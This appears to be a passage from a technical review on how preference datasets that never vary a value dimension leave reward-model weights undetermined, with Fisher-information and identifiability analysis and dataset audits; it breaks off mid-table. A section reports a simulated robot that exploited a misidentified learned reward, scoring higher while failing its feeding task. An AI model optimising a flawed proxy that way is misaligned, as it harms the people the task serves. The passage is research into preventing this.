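# Detecting value dimensions that no training example ever varied

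## What it means for training data never to vary a value

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. A developer has a language model write two or more replies to the same prompt and asks people which they prefer. The developer uses many such choices to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a numerical score. The developer then trains the language model further to produce replies that score well. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) survey the method from a statistical perspective in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, and note that automatic checkers can now supply the reward for mathematics and code, while tone, safety and helpfulness still depend on human comparisons.

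A preference dataset consists of prompts, candidate replies and people's choices between those replies. If the replies being compared never differ in some respect that people care about (a value dimension), the choices carry no information about it, and something other than the data determines how the trained system behaves in that respect.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one about how healing takes time. If the developer samples candidate replies from a model and every one is secular, the people who wanted a spiritual reply still pick the warmer or the shorter of two secular replies, and the dataset records their choice as an ordinary preference. The example is hypothetical,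 but the paper supports it with a survey of 15,000 people and tests of 21 language models.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

Here r(A) is the score of reply A. If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A reply that leads by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one that leads by 3 wins about 95% of the time. Fitting the model means searching for the function r that makes the recorded choices most probable. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

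In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum, r = w·φ, where the feature map φ turns each reply into a list of numbers and w holds one weight per number. In practice, φ is usually several thousand values that a language model computes as it reads the prompt and the reply. The difference in score between replies A and B is then w·(φ(A) − φ(B)), and fitting the reward model becomes, as Liu and colleagues put it, a logistic regression on feature differences.

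In an example with invented numbers, each reply has a value from 0 to 1 for warmth, length and religious framing. Secular reply A has the values (0.8, 0.5, 0) and secular reply B has (0.4, 0.9, 0), so the feature difference is (0.4, −0.4, 0). With a weight of 2 on warmth and 0.5 on length, A scores 0.6 higher, which gives it a 65% chance of winning. The weight on religious framing is multiplied by zero, so the chance is 65% whether that weight is −3, 0 or 3. The weight also has no effect on any other pair of secular replies.

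The model then compares a spiritual reply with a secular one of equal warmth and length. The feature difference is (0, 0, 1), and the predicted chance that people choose the spiritual reply is 5%, 50% or 95%, depending on which of the three weights the model has. All three fit the dataset equally well.

The weight a reward model gives to a value that its training data never varied may come from the language model it started from. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) looked at which single word reward models scored highest as an answer to what is "the greatest thing ever". A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. This shows that identical comparisons can leave room for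 different values, but it does not isolate an unvaried dimension, since the data may well have contained some relevant comparisons.

Some developers use direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the same formula, so a feature that both replies share cancels there too.

### The variation has to fall inside a pair

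A developer might build a dataset of replies to bereaved users with two models, one that always writes religious replies and one that always writes secular ones, and take half the replies from each. If both replies in each pair come from the same model, every comparison is between two religious replies or two secular ones. The feature difference on religious framing is then zero in every pair, just as it would be if the dataset had no religious replies. A search for words like "prayer" would still suggest good coverage.

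This holds even if the reward is not a weighted sum. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to the reward does not change the fit to the data, because both replies answer the same prompt. The same algebra applies to any property that the two replies in a pair always share. For example, if both replies in each pair are religious or neither is, a bonus of any size for religious replies cancels in every comparison.

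A model can still learn from such a dataset which religious replies are better than other religious replies, and even that warmth counts for more in a religious reply than in a secular one. But nothing in the dataset places the two groups on a common scale. *ResponseRank* (2025), which proposes a way to learn from the strength of preferences, notes more generally that scores are comparable only between items or features connected by similar training comparisons. A few pairs that compare a religious reply with a secular one would connect the two groups, though the connection would be noisy at first.

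Prompts about religion do little on their own to vary whether the replies are religious or secular. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) examined PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. It found that on subjects such as abortion and religion, the paired replies differed in whether they engaged with the question or declined to answer. Labels on pairs like these measure how people feel about refusals, and could leave a preference between religious and secular answers unmeasured even though religion comes up often in the prompts.

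### Four kinds of gap

The bereavement example is the simplest kind, in which a named feature stays constant. Somebody has thought of religious framing, can score replies for it, and finds that the feature differences are all zero. Lava is likewise constant for a robot trained only on terrain without it. The hard part is getting a feature onto the candidate list, the list of possibly relevant dimensions that someone draws up before looking at the data. Once the feature is listed, a few lines of code can find the gap.

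Two features can also be confounded, meaning that they vary only together. Suppose some pairs contain a spiritual reply, but it is always longer than the other reply by the same margin. Both columns now hold non-zero numbers, so checking one feature at a time doesn't reveal the problem. If the two differences always equal some number d, the features enter the model only as w₁d + w₂d, and the choices determine only the sum of the weights. Weights of 2 on faith and 0 on length fit as well as 0 and 2, or 5 and −3.

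Perfect confounding is rare in real data, but a strong correlation causes a milder form of the same problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found this using UltraFeedback, a public dataset with ratings of each reply's truthfulness and of how well it follows instructions. They generated preference labels from a fixed rule that combined the two ratings, then trained reward models on subsets in which the ratings were more or less correlated. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9 (it is 0.63 in the full dataset), accuracy on new pairs like those in training fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, but accuracy on pairs where the two qualities conflicted fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. More data would eventually separate two partly correlated features, but not two perfectly correlated ones.

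In a third kind of gap, the model's internal representation contains the dimension, but nobody has named it. The thousands of numbers in φ are unlabeled, and a concept such as religious framing typically corresponds to a direction, which is a weighted mixture of many of them. Arithmetic alone can find directions along which the paired replies hardly differ, but it can't determine what those directions mean.

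Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, name such directions. They have a language model write reasons for choosing each of two options, condense the reasons into ten or fifteen named dimensions, and fit the direction in φ that best tracks each one. For chatbot replies, fifteen named dimensions captured 6% of the variance in feature differences between randomly paired replies, whereas the best fifteen directions, named or not, would have captured about seven times as much. Much of the remaining variance may not interest anyone. The reasons also come from contrasts between existing options. The method could in principle find a dimension that varies across a collection of replies but never within a labelled pair, but the reasons would be unlikely to mention faith if the collection had no spiritual replies. Some directions may have no existing word. *We Can't Understand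 AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people will have to coin terms for concepts that machines use and humans do not, and gives the chess program AlphaZero as an example.

The worst case is a dimension that the representation lacks. If a reward model reads transcripts of spoken condolences, a gentle delivery and a brusque one produce the same text and the same φ. People may hear the difference and choose consistently, but the reward model cannot distinguish their choices from noise. Neither collecting more comparisons nor analyzing φ helps. The reward model needs an input that includes the missing information. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) study causes of failure in simulated robots, including cases where the learner cannot observe some of what determines the true reward.

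### Features that varied and made no difference

A fitted weight near zero can result when a feature varied and people ignored it, or when the feature never varied. Movva and colleagues report an example of the first case from Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues collected. Some replies said that the answer depended on the user's preferences and circumstances, while the alternative gave a definite recommendation. This feature appeared in 12% of the data and shifted a reply's chance of winning by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from no effect. This is evidence that those annotators, at least, were nearly indifferent to it. When a feature never varied, its effect can't be estimated from the data, so a weight of zero on it is just the default.

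*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models the log-odds of a choice as a default tendency plus the true difference in value multiplied by the attention the judge gives it. A near-even split can then mean that two replies are about equally good, or that one is much better but few judges noticed, as might happen when the other is fluent but subtly misleading. Xing proves that choice frequencies alone cannot separate value from attention, however many labels one collects. The reward model therefore learns no more from an overlooked difference than from an absent one. A check for unvaried dimensions will miss this problem because the replies did differ, and new pairs of the same kind will not fix it unless the judges also get more time or better help.

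### Which dimensions are unvaried, and which of them matter

Detection splits into two questions. One is which dimensions are unvaried in a given dataset. The other is which of those matter to people.

Whether a value varied depends only on the candidate replies, so a developer can check this before paying for any labels. Movva and colleagues draw a related distinction between the preferences a dataset can measure, because the replies differ, and the preferences its labels express. Labels can express preferences only about features that varied, so they cannot show whether people care about something they never had the chance to choose.

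Every dataset has endless unvaried dimensions, so the question of which ones matter is unavoidable. Perhaps no reply to the bereaved user is in verse, or in Latin, or mentions the moon, but hardly anyone would mind. People easily tell which differences are likely to matter. Wojtowicz and colleagues give the example of a student who picks Brown University over Penn State. An onlooker would attribute the choice to the small classes and the liberal arts, not to Brown's earlier place in the alphabet. The Bradley–Terry model does not include information about which explanations are plausible, so that information has to come from outside the comparisons, for instance from surveys, interviews, or what a language model has learned about people.

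Zhang and colleagues already knew which dimension to test. They took the contrast between secular and traditional values from decades of survey research, then checked whether language models' replies varied along it. This is a sound way to measure a suspected gap. It helps less with a dimension that nobody suspects, and people may be slow to suspect one because the replies they see are all alike.

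### Why the answer is wanted before deployment

Researchers usually test a reward model by measuring its accuracy on comparisons held out from training, which come from the same source as the training data. If every training pair is secular, so is every test pair, and a model can score perfectly even if it puts an arbitrary weight on religious framing.

Problems can arise when training uses the score as a target. Liu and colleagues explain that optimisation changes which outputs occur and can move the system towards replies that were rare or absent in the preference data, where the score may be wrong even if it was accurate on the old pairs. Developers usually slow this drift by adding a penalty for moving far from the starting model. In the bereavement case, the result might then be mild. With a weight near zero, a chatbot that began secular would stay secular, and religious mourners would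 get replies that suit them badly. An accidental positive weight would reward sermons to atheists as well as believers.

Confounded features caused a reward model to fail in a simulated feeding task. Tien and colleagues trained the model on about 52,000 comparisons of a robot arm bringing a spoon to a person's mouth. Nearly all the runs approached from the front, so the distance to the mouth shrank together with the signed gap, which turns negative once the spoon has passed the mouth. The model learned to reward a smaller signed gap, yet it ranked 97.6% of held-out comparisons correctly. A robot trained on this learned reward carried the spoon towards the head and even behind it. It succeeded in 60% of trials, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward, but its score under the learned reward was more than twice as high.

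Theory also gives a reason to expect harm. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people value and limited resources for producing them. A designer writes a proxy reward that includes only some of the attributes. If optimisation converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum, because otherwise the optimiser could reduce that attribute, use the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, and raise its score. The argument assumes that all the attributes compete for the same resources. Faith and warmth hardly compete in a condolence message, so the argument applies only loosely to that example. It also covers only attributes with no weight in the reward, whereas a learned reward may put an accidental weight on an unvaried dimension.

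Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, report a similar objection from the philosopher Neth, that a proxy may respond to every attribute and still be too simple. Their own models allow for this. In a finite world where people regard no outcome as perfect, they find that unlimited optimisation of a proxy that misjudges a single outcome can lead to the worst outcome. The results show that such proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. Cross and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on training before deployment alone, and should also limit how hard a system optimises, for example by having it choose at random among its better options. A search for unvaried dimensions would not be enough alone either, since it could find some gaps and miss others.

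## Theory: what unvaried data leave undetermined

Before anyone labels a set of comparisons, a developer can use the Fisher information matrix to calculate how much information the labels could provide about each weight in the reward model. The matrix measures how quickly the probability of the labels falls as the weights move away from their best-fitting values. If the information about a weight is zero, the weight can take any value without making the labels less probable.

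### The Fisher information of a set of comparisons

Let d be the feature difference for one pair, and let y be 1 if the person chooses the first reply and 0 if they choose the second. In the linear Bradley–Terry model, the probability that y is 1 is p = σ(w·d). The logarithm of the probability of all the labels together is

log L(w) = Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

where the sum runs over the pairs. The derivative of σ(t) is σ(t)(1 − σ(t)), and after some cancelling, the derivative of the sum with respect to w comes to Σ (y − p)d. Differentiating again gives −Σ p(1 − p)ddᵀ, where ddᵀ is a square table whose entry in row j and column k is the product of the jth and kth feature differences. The Fisher information is this expression with the sign reversed:

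I(w) = Σ p(1 − p)ddᵀ

The labels have dropped out. Only the replies (through d) and the weights (through p) remain.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the same formula for the last layer of a neural reward model and use it to choose which comparisons to label. A pair adds more information when its replies differ more and when it is harder to predict which reply will be preferred. They compare a predictable pair to a chess game between a world champion and a beginner, which reveals little about either player. With enough labels, the inverse of I(w) approximates the covariance matrix of the fitted weights, so the square roots of its diagonal entries approximate the weights' standard errors.

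If both replies in every pair have the same value of feature k, the kth feature difference is always zero. Every product that includes it is also zero, so the kth row and column of the matrix contain only zeros. The matrix therefore has no inverse, and the weight on feature k has no finite standard error. More labels on pairs that also match on feature k would leave that row and column at zero.

As an invented example, a developer scores replies for accuracy, length and religious framing, and collects 100 labels on each of three kinds of pair. In the first kind, one reply is more accurate by 1. In the second, one is longer by 1. In the third, one is more accurate by 1 and shorter by 1. All the replies are secular. If the true weights on accuracy and length are 1 and 0.5, the information matrix is:

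| | Accuracy | Length | Religious framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 43.2 | −23.5 | 0 |
| Length | −23.5 | 47.0 | 0 |
| Religious framing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Inverting the 2×2 matrix for accuracy and length gives standard errors of about 0.18 and 0.17, so the developer can estimate both weights fairly well. But the developer can't tell whether the weight on religious framing is 0 or −5, because both values give every recorded label exactly the same probability.

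A new pair then has two equally long replies, one religious and one secular, and the religious reply is more accurate by 1. With a weight of 0 on framing, the religious reply scores 1 point higher than the secular one, and the model gives it a 0.73 chance of winning. With a weight of −5, it scores 4 points lower, and its chance is 0.02. If the developer had collected 10,000 labels on each kind of pair, the standard errors on accuracy and length would be ten times smaller, but the two predictions would be as far apart as before.

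### Confounded dimensions have no zero row

A search for zero rows misses confounded features. Suppose the developer has only two kinds of pairs, again with 100 labels each. In the first, one reply is more accurate than the other by 1. In the second, a spiritual reply is paired with a secular one that is shorter by 1. The information about accuracy is 19.7, and all four entries for length and framing are 23.5. No row is zero, but the matrix still has no inverse because the length and framing rows are identical.

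The general test is to look at directions as well as at single features. For any direction v, the information is

vᵀI(w)v = Σ p(1 − p)(v·d)²

Since p(1 − p) is always positive, this is zero exactly when v·d is zero for every pair. Here the direction is length minus framing, v = (0, 1, −1), because length and framing both vary but always differ by the same amount within a pair. The labels therefore determine only that the two weights add up to 0.5, so weights of 0.5 on length and 0 on framing fit as well as 3 and −2.5. For a spiritual reply and a secular one of equal accuracy and length, the first set of weights gives the spiritual reply a 50% chance of being preferred, and the second gives it 8%.

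*The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on personalising models, states the general condition. Two sets of weights predict the same choices exactly when their difference, multiplied by the feature difference d, gives zero for every pair. If the feature differences span the whole space, only one set of weights is possible. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model* (2026) restates this condition as a check on the rank of a matrix. It also notes that a model with shared features sometimes doesn't need comparisons between groups of items. For example, suppose nobody compares a religious reply with a secular one. Because the weight on warmth is the same in both groups, comparisons within each group can still determine it, but they can't determine the weight on religious framing.

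In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a related result that does not require the score to be a weighted sum. If people's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model that the learner can represent, then with unlimited data the fitted model recovers the right choice probabilities for the pairs that occur in the data, but the result does not guarantee this for other pairs.

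When features are strongly but not perfectly correlated, the matrix still has an inverse, but the fitted weights are less precise. If the differences on two features have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of each fitted weight is roughly 1/(1 − ρ²) times what it would be without the correlation, or about 5 times at 0.9 and 50 times at 0.99. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar view the problem in terms of the pairs in which the two features favour different replies, since those pairs show which feature people put first. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the share of such pairs is 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π, which falls from half of all pairs when ρ is 0 to 14% at 0.9 and none at 1.

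### What sets the weight when the data do not

Training always produces some weight for an unvaried dimension, and the training method determines which one.

Bayesian methods start from a prior, the distribution over weights that the developer assumed before seeing any labels. With a normal prior of variance σ² centred on zero, Shen and colleagues add 1/σ² to each diagonal entry of the information matrix, so the determinant cannot be zero. In the first example, the entry for religious framing becomes 1/σ², and the variance of that weight is still σ² after training. If the prior has a standard deviation of 5, a weight of −5 remains quite plausible. Averaged over all the plausible weights, the chance that the religious but more accurate reply wins is a little under 0.6. This estimate is better than 0.73 because it includes the uncertainty about framing. Inverse reward design, a method for interpreting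 a reward that a designer wrote by hand, keeps a similar distribution over possible rewards.

Most developers fit a single set of weights, often with a penalty on large ones. The penalty pushes the weight on an unvaried feature to zero, because that weight doesn't affect how well the model fits the labels. In the confounded example, a penalty on the squares of the weights puts about 0.25 each on length and framing. If people cared only about length, the model would wrongly attribute half of length's effect to framing. The split also depends on the arbitrary choice of units. If the developer had recorded length in smaller units, making the difference 2 instead of 1, the weight on framing would have been about 0.1.

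With no penalty, gradient descent leaves the framing weight at its starting value. Each step changes the weights by a multiple of (y − p)d, and the framing entry of d is zero, so a weight that starts at −5 ends at −5.

Pretrained networks are harder to predict. Their features overlap, so a prayer may score highly on whatever features represent warmth. A reward model that learned from secular replies that people like warmth will then also favour prayers, even though no training comparison included one. If training adjusts the whole network and not just the last layer, learning about secular replies can also change the features of religious ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length treatment of deep learning theory, describes such extrapolation as potentially useful but underdetermined outside the coverage of the data. Consistent with this, Christian and colleagues found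 that reward models built on Gemma and Llama kept different values after training on the same preferences.

### Positivity and latent positivity

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar reach a similar conclusion using causal inference, without assuming that rewards are linear. They treat a prompt and its two replies as a treatment, like a drug in a medical trial, and the label as the outcome. A person has a potential label for every prompt and pair of replies they might see, but the dataset records labels only for the few they did see. Estimating the missing labels requires three assumptions.

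Consistency means that the recorded label is the one the person would give to that prompt and those replies. Unconfoundedness means that the texts people see are independent of the labels they would give. This assumption fails in one of the paper's examples, where medical experts ask technical questions, receive replies full of jargon, and like jargon more than other users do. Positivity means that every prompt and pair of replies has some chance of appearing in the data.

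The paper's first proposition is that if positivity, unconfoundedness and consistency all hold, the average label people would give to a prompt and two replies equals the average label in the data for those texts. The proof first uses positivity and unconfoundedness to replace the average over everyone with the average over people who saw the texts. It then uses consistency to replace those people's potential labels with their recorded ones.

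Language data can't realistically satisfy this form of positivity, because almost every reply is new. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore summarize the texts by a limited set of underlying features, and assume that these capture everything about a prompt and reply that affects the reward (latent sufficiency). Latent positivity then requires only that every combination of feature values, across the prompt and both replies, has some chance of appearing. Their second proposition is that, given these two assumptions plus consistency and unconfoundedness, the average label for an unseen pair equals the average label for observed pairs with the same feature values.

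In the bereavement example, the combination of a grieving user, a spiritual reply and a secular reply has probability zero. People still have a preference between the two replies, so the quantity the developer wants exists, but the formula for estimating it averages over no cases. A reward model will still output a number, but the proposition gives no reason to trust it.

Latent sufficiency and latent positivity are also hard to satisfy together. To be confident that no important feature is missing, a developer would list as many as possible, but each addition multiplies the combinations that the data must contain. With 20 yes-or-no features per reply, there are over a trillion possible ordered pairs of feature lists. The paper notes that its assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. If the reward is a weighted sum of the 20 features, 20 suitable kinds of pair are enough to determine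 every weight. A linear model needs far less variation because it restricts how features can combine, but each feature must still differ between the two replies in at least one pair.

An experiment in the same paper tests what happens when the overlap disappears entirely. It uses a version of HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic, in which some labels reflect how helpful a reply is and others how harmless. Some prompts come from people seeking help and others from people trying to provoke harmful replies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often the judge's objective, helpfulness or harmlessness, matched the type of prompt, then tested reward models on mismatched cases. The simplest model received the objective as an extra input. The most elaborate model was trained to carry less information about the objective in its internal representation.

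When objective and prompt type were independent, the simple model was right on 60.0% of mismatched cases and the elaborate one on 63.7%. When they matched 90% of the time, the figures were 55.9% and 58.9%. When they always matched, the figures were 54.9% and 53.5%. The elaborate model therefore did better only when the training data included some mismatched examples. The data lacked combinations of judge and prompt, not kinds of reply, and some of the labels were synthetic, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about missing kinds of reply.

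### Rewards that unlimited comparisons cannot separate

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what unlimited comparisons by a person would determine about a reward function. The function gives a number to each transition, which consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. The person compares sequences of transitions, with Bradley–Terry noise in their choices. If they compare every possible sequence, including single steps and empty sequences, their choices fix the reward for every transition that can occur, but the reward for impossible transitions can still be anything.

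If the person compares only complete runs from a starting state, more of the reward remains undetermined. The reward can take any value on transitions that no run reaches. It can also move earlier or later within a run, as long as the total for every run changes by the same amount. If a robot trains where no route leads to lava, its reward for entering lava could be a large penalty or a large bonus, and no comparison of its runs would reveal which. A real preference dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible comparisons, so it leaves at least this much undetermined.

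Such ambiguity is often harmless. For example, a robot that can't reach lava doesn't need to know the reward there. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) formalizes this by grouping reward functions that produce identical data. The ambiguity doesn't matter for a planned use if all the reward functions within each group lead to the same result, such as the same best policy.

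Skalse and Abate study learning from an agent's behaviour rather than from comparisons. They find that for two standard models of imperfect behaviour, the ambiguity does no harm if the learned reward is used only in the environment where it was learned. But if a new environment changes the effects of actions in even one state, every group of rewards that the behaviour cannot distinguish contains rewards that disagree about which policies are better, by essentially the largest amount the distance measure allows. This worst-case result assumes that the reward can depend on the state that follows an action. For a chatbot, a comparable change of environment might be a user asking for a prayer, or reinforcement learning that drifts towards religious replies.

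### Why labels cannot reveal whether an unvaried direction matters

These results lead to an argument about what a search for gaps can and can't do.

1. Once a developer has chosen a feature map, they can calculate the feature difference for every pair and stack the results in a matrix. Linear algebra then finds every direction v along which no pair differs. This step needs no labels.
2. For any such direction, adding a multiple of v to the weights leaves w·d unchanged for every pair. The old and new weights therefore give the same probability to any set of labels.
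3. Suppose that in one world people are indifferent to v, and in another they dislike it strongly. If the two worlds are otherwise alike, the labels in both follow the same distribution, however many the developer collects.
4. A method that uses only the pairs and labels must then flag v as important equally often in the two worlds. If it raises the alarm 90% of the time when people care, it also does so 90% of the time when they don't.

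Skalse and Abate prove a general version that also covers a learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to choose some rewards over others that fit the data equally well. If two possible true rewards produce the same data, a learner with a fixed bias infers the same reward in both cases. It can be right in both only if the difference between the two doesn't matter for the planned use. So no inductive bias makes a learner succeed for every possible true reward unless any reward that fits the data would be good enough for that use.

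Richer labels don't change this if they describe the same pairs of replies. *ResponseRank* uses the strength of preferences, but according to the paper, its method has the same limits on identification as Bradley–Terry. Knowing how strongly someone prefers one secular reply to another doesn't tell us how they would rank a spiritual one.

Poor model fit can't reveal a dimension that never varied in the training data. Xing describes a test of fit that sums the log-odds of choices around a cycle, such as A against B, B against C, and C against A. If the sum isn't zero, no single score per reply can explain the choices exactly. Religious framing that never varies contributes nothing to any of these log-odds, so it can't make the sum nonzero. Poor fit can sometimes expose a feature that varies but is absent from the feature map, because people's choices then depend on something the model can't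 represent.

The argument applies only to the pairs and labels. If an annotator also comments that they would have liked a prayer, the two worlds can be told apart.

### Whether structure or prior knowledge can supply the answer

One reply to this argument is that developers always combine labels with assumptions about what rewards look like, and that good assumptions could rule out most of the alternatives.

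Some restrictions on the weights do help. *The Missing Coefficients* requires every weight to be zero or more, which makes sense when people want each feature. In the confounded example, this rule would usefully confine the weights on length and framing to between 0 and 0.5 each. In the first example, it would exclude −5 but still allow 0 or 10. The rule would also be a mistake for religious framing, since some people dislike it.

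Another common assumption is sparsity, meaning that people care about only a few features. Skalse and Abate show that restricting the set of rewards can reduce ambiguity, provided that the true reward belongs to the set and the learner only chooses rewards from that set. If the true reward belongs to the set only with some probability, the guarantee holds with that probability. But when a feature never varied, preferring sparse rewards sets its weight to zero, which is right only if people don't care about it. In the confounded example, putting all the weight on length is as sparse as putting it all on framing, so assuming sparsity doesn't settle which is right.

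Knowledge of people, for instance from a survey or a hospital chaplain, is more useful because it separates the two worlds. This doesn't contradict the argument, since the knowledge comes from outside the labels. But its accuracy matters a great deal, because the existing labels can't correct it.

New labels can determine a weight that the original data left undetermined. Suppose the developer adds 100 comparisons between spiritual and secular replies that are otherwise alike. If people are indifferent on average, the standard error on the weight for religious framing falls from infinity to 0.2. If the true weight is −5, the standard error is larger, about 1.2, but people will reject the spiritual reply about 99 times out of 100, which is enough to show that they strongly prefer secular replies. Testing a dimension therefore takes few labels once someone has thought of it and can produce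 replies that differ on it.

### Most unvaried directions are trivial

Linear algebra is little help in choosing which dimensions to test, because it identifies too many unvaried directions. Liu and colleagues list the number of features in the representations of several language models, from 768 for the smallest GPT-2 to 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3. A dataset can't cover more directions than it has pairs, so 1,000 comparisons that use LLaMA 7B's features leave at least 3,096 directions with no variation. Most of these presumably correspond to nothing that people care about, or to quirks of the network with no meaning in ordinary language.

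In a larger dataset, the replies may differ at least slightly along every direction, but there will usually be many directions along which they barely differ. Pukdee and colleagues measure the worst case with a quantity they call connectivity. In the linear case, it is the smallest ratio, over all directions, of how much the training pairs vary to how much the replies in a reference collection vary. The reference collection represents the replies that the reward model will have to judge. The ratio does not depend on a feature's units, because measuring the feature on a larger scale increases both quantities by the same factor.

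Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback prompts and replies, using another reward model's judgements as the correct answers. Two safety-focused datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had the lowest connectivity to the test data, and models trained on them were right about 74% and 75% of the time. SHP had the highest connectivity and reached 78%. UltraFeedback had lower connectivity than SHP but reached 82%, which the researchers attribute to larger score differences between its replies. Four datasets are too few to separate the effect of connectivity from that of their other differences. Accuracy also didn't always rise with connectivity, since PKU-SafeRLHF had about a quarter of HH-RLHF's connectivity and did slightly better.

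In simulations where they knew the true reward, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not ensure good accuracy. They caution that low connectivity shows only that some reward functions would be hard to learn, and the true reward function may not be one of them.

A concept that people care about may not line up with any single unvaried direction. Religious framing, for example, could lie partly along directions that the pairs cover and partly along ones they don't. If someone supplies the direction for religious framing, a developer can calculate how much of it the pairs don't cover. Without a named concept, the unvaried directions form a space with no natural axes. Any rotation of them describes the same gap, so there is no particular reason to examine the first ten in a list.

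The reference collection in Pukdee and colleagues' measure can narrow the search by excluding directions along which realistic replies never differ. This works only if the collection is more varied than the training data. If a developer draws both from the same secular chatbot, neither varies in religious framing, so the ratio along that direction is zero divided by zero and the measure gives no information about it.

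## Audits of existing preference datasets

Prompting a language model for contrasting replies and selecting from them by hand can produce a reference collection that varies more than the training data. Zhang and colleagues did this for 60 everyday prompts. They asked 15,000 people to choose among the replies, then checked how much of the same range 21 language models produced by themselves.

### What people chose and what models wrote

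To decide what should vary, they used the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about their beliefs for decades. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived two main dimensions from its answers. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority, national pride) to secular-rational values (reason, evidence, individual choice). The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first and are associated with low trust and tolerance, to self-expression values such as environmental protection, gender equality and a say in decisions.

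Before the main survey, Zhang and colleagues looked for values they might have overlooked. They started with four dimensions: the two above, individualism against collectivism, and views on gender roles and the family. About 200 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India) judged prepared replies to ten prompts, and could describe a better reply if none suited them. Participants also wrote their preferred replies to four more prompts. The researchers coded each written reply for the values in it, including any outside the four dimensions. They kept all four for the main survey and gave the most space to the Inglehart–Welzel pair, which separated people best. They acknowledge that they could have missed a value that appeared in neither the prepared replies nor the participants' answers.

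In the main survey, each person saw 20 of the 60 prompts, which ranged from productivity tips to help with a wedding toast. Each prompt came with four short replies: two that took opposite sides of a value dimension, a balanced one, and a default reply from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. About 70% of the prompts concerned an Inglehart–Welzel dimension. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression reply scored 1, the balanced one 0.5 and the opposite one 0. A person's position was the average of their scores. In every country, positions centred on the balanced score but spread in all directions.

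The 21 models then answered the same prompts, and a judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced reply. In English, nearly every model fell in the secular-rational, self-expression corner, which contained only 41% of people's positions. Models leaned the same way, but less strongly, in French, Italian and Portuguese. In Hindi, some moved towards traditional and survival values.

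The 41% figure is probably less precise than it looks. The analysis excludes choices of the default Llama reply, which people in the United States chose 61% of the time. About 14 of the 20 prompts an American saw concerned the two dimensions, so only five or six scored choices would remain, or roughly three per dimension. Someone who picked at random among the other three replies would average below 0.2 or above 0.8 about 30% of the time, so some of the apparent disagreement between people may be noise. With the default replies included, positions shift towards self-expression, though a sizeable group in every country still leans towards survival values.

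### Sampling replies that differ on purpose

People labeling a preference dataset compare only the replies they see together, so the range within each set of candidates matters more than the model's average position. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four replies from the same model and counted how many sets included at least one reply on the traditional side. Averaged over the models, 15% did, and 30% included at least one reply on the survival side.

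If each reply independently had the same chance p of being traditional, a set of four would include at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁴. For that probability to be 15%, p would be about 4%, and a developer would need 23 replies per prompt to have a 60% chance of getting a traditional one. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably widen the range of values.

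Negatively correlated sampling makes a reply less likely when the set already has one of the same kind. The researchers did this by asking a single model for all four replies at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values" and a rule about formatting. Coverage of traditional values rose to 60% and of survival values to 53%, so the models could evidently write such replies but rarely did so by default.

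The next experiment tested whether the wider range helps training. It used the opening prompts from PRISM, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, to build three datasets with different replies. In the first, Llama 3.3 70B sampled four replies to each prompt independently. The second kept PRISM's original replies, from 21 models. In the third, Llama wrote four replies to each prompt by negatively correlated sampling.

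A GPT-4o judge, not a person, labelled these datasets. It simulated a user who always wants traditional replies, for example, by picking the most traditional of the four replies in each set. If all four were equally secular, the pick was arbitrary.

Zhang and colleagues trained two Llama models towards each of the four values, then had the same judge compare each trained model's answers with the original model's. A win rate of 50% means no detectable shift. The ranges below cover both models and three training methods: imitating the chosen replies, direct preference optimisation, and reinforcement learning with the judge's verdicts as the reward.

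| Value trained towards | One model, independent replies | 21 models, independent replies | One model, negatively correlated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
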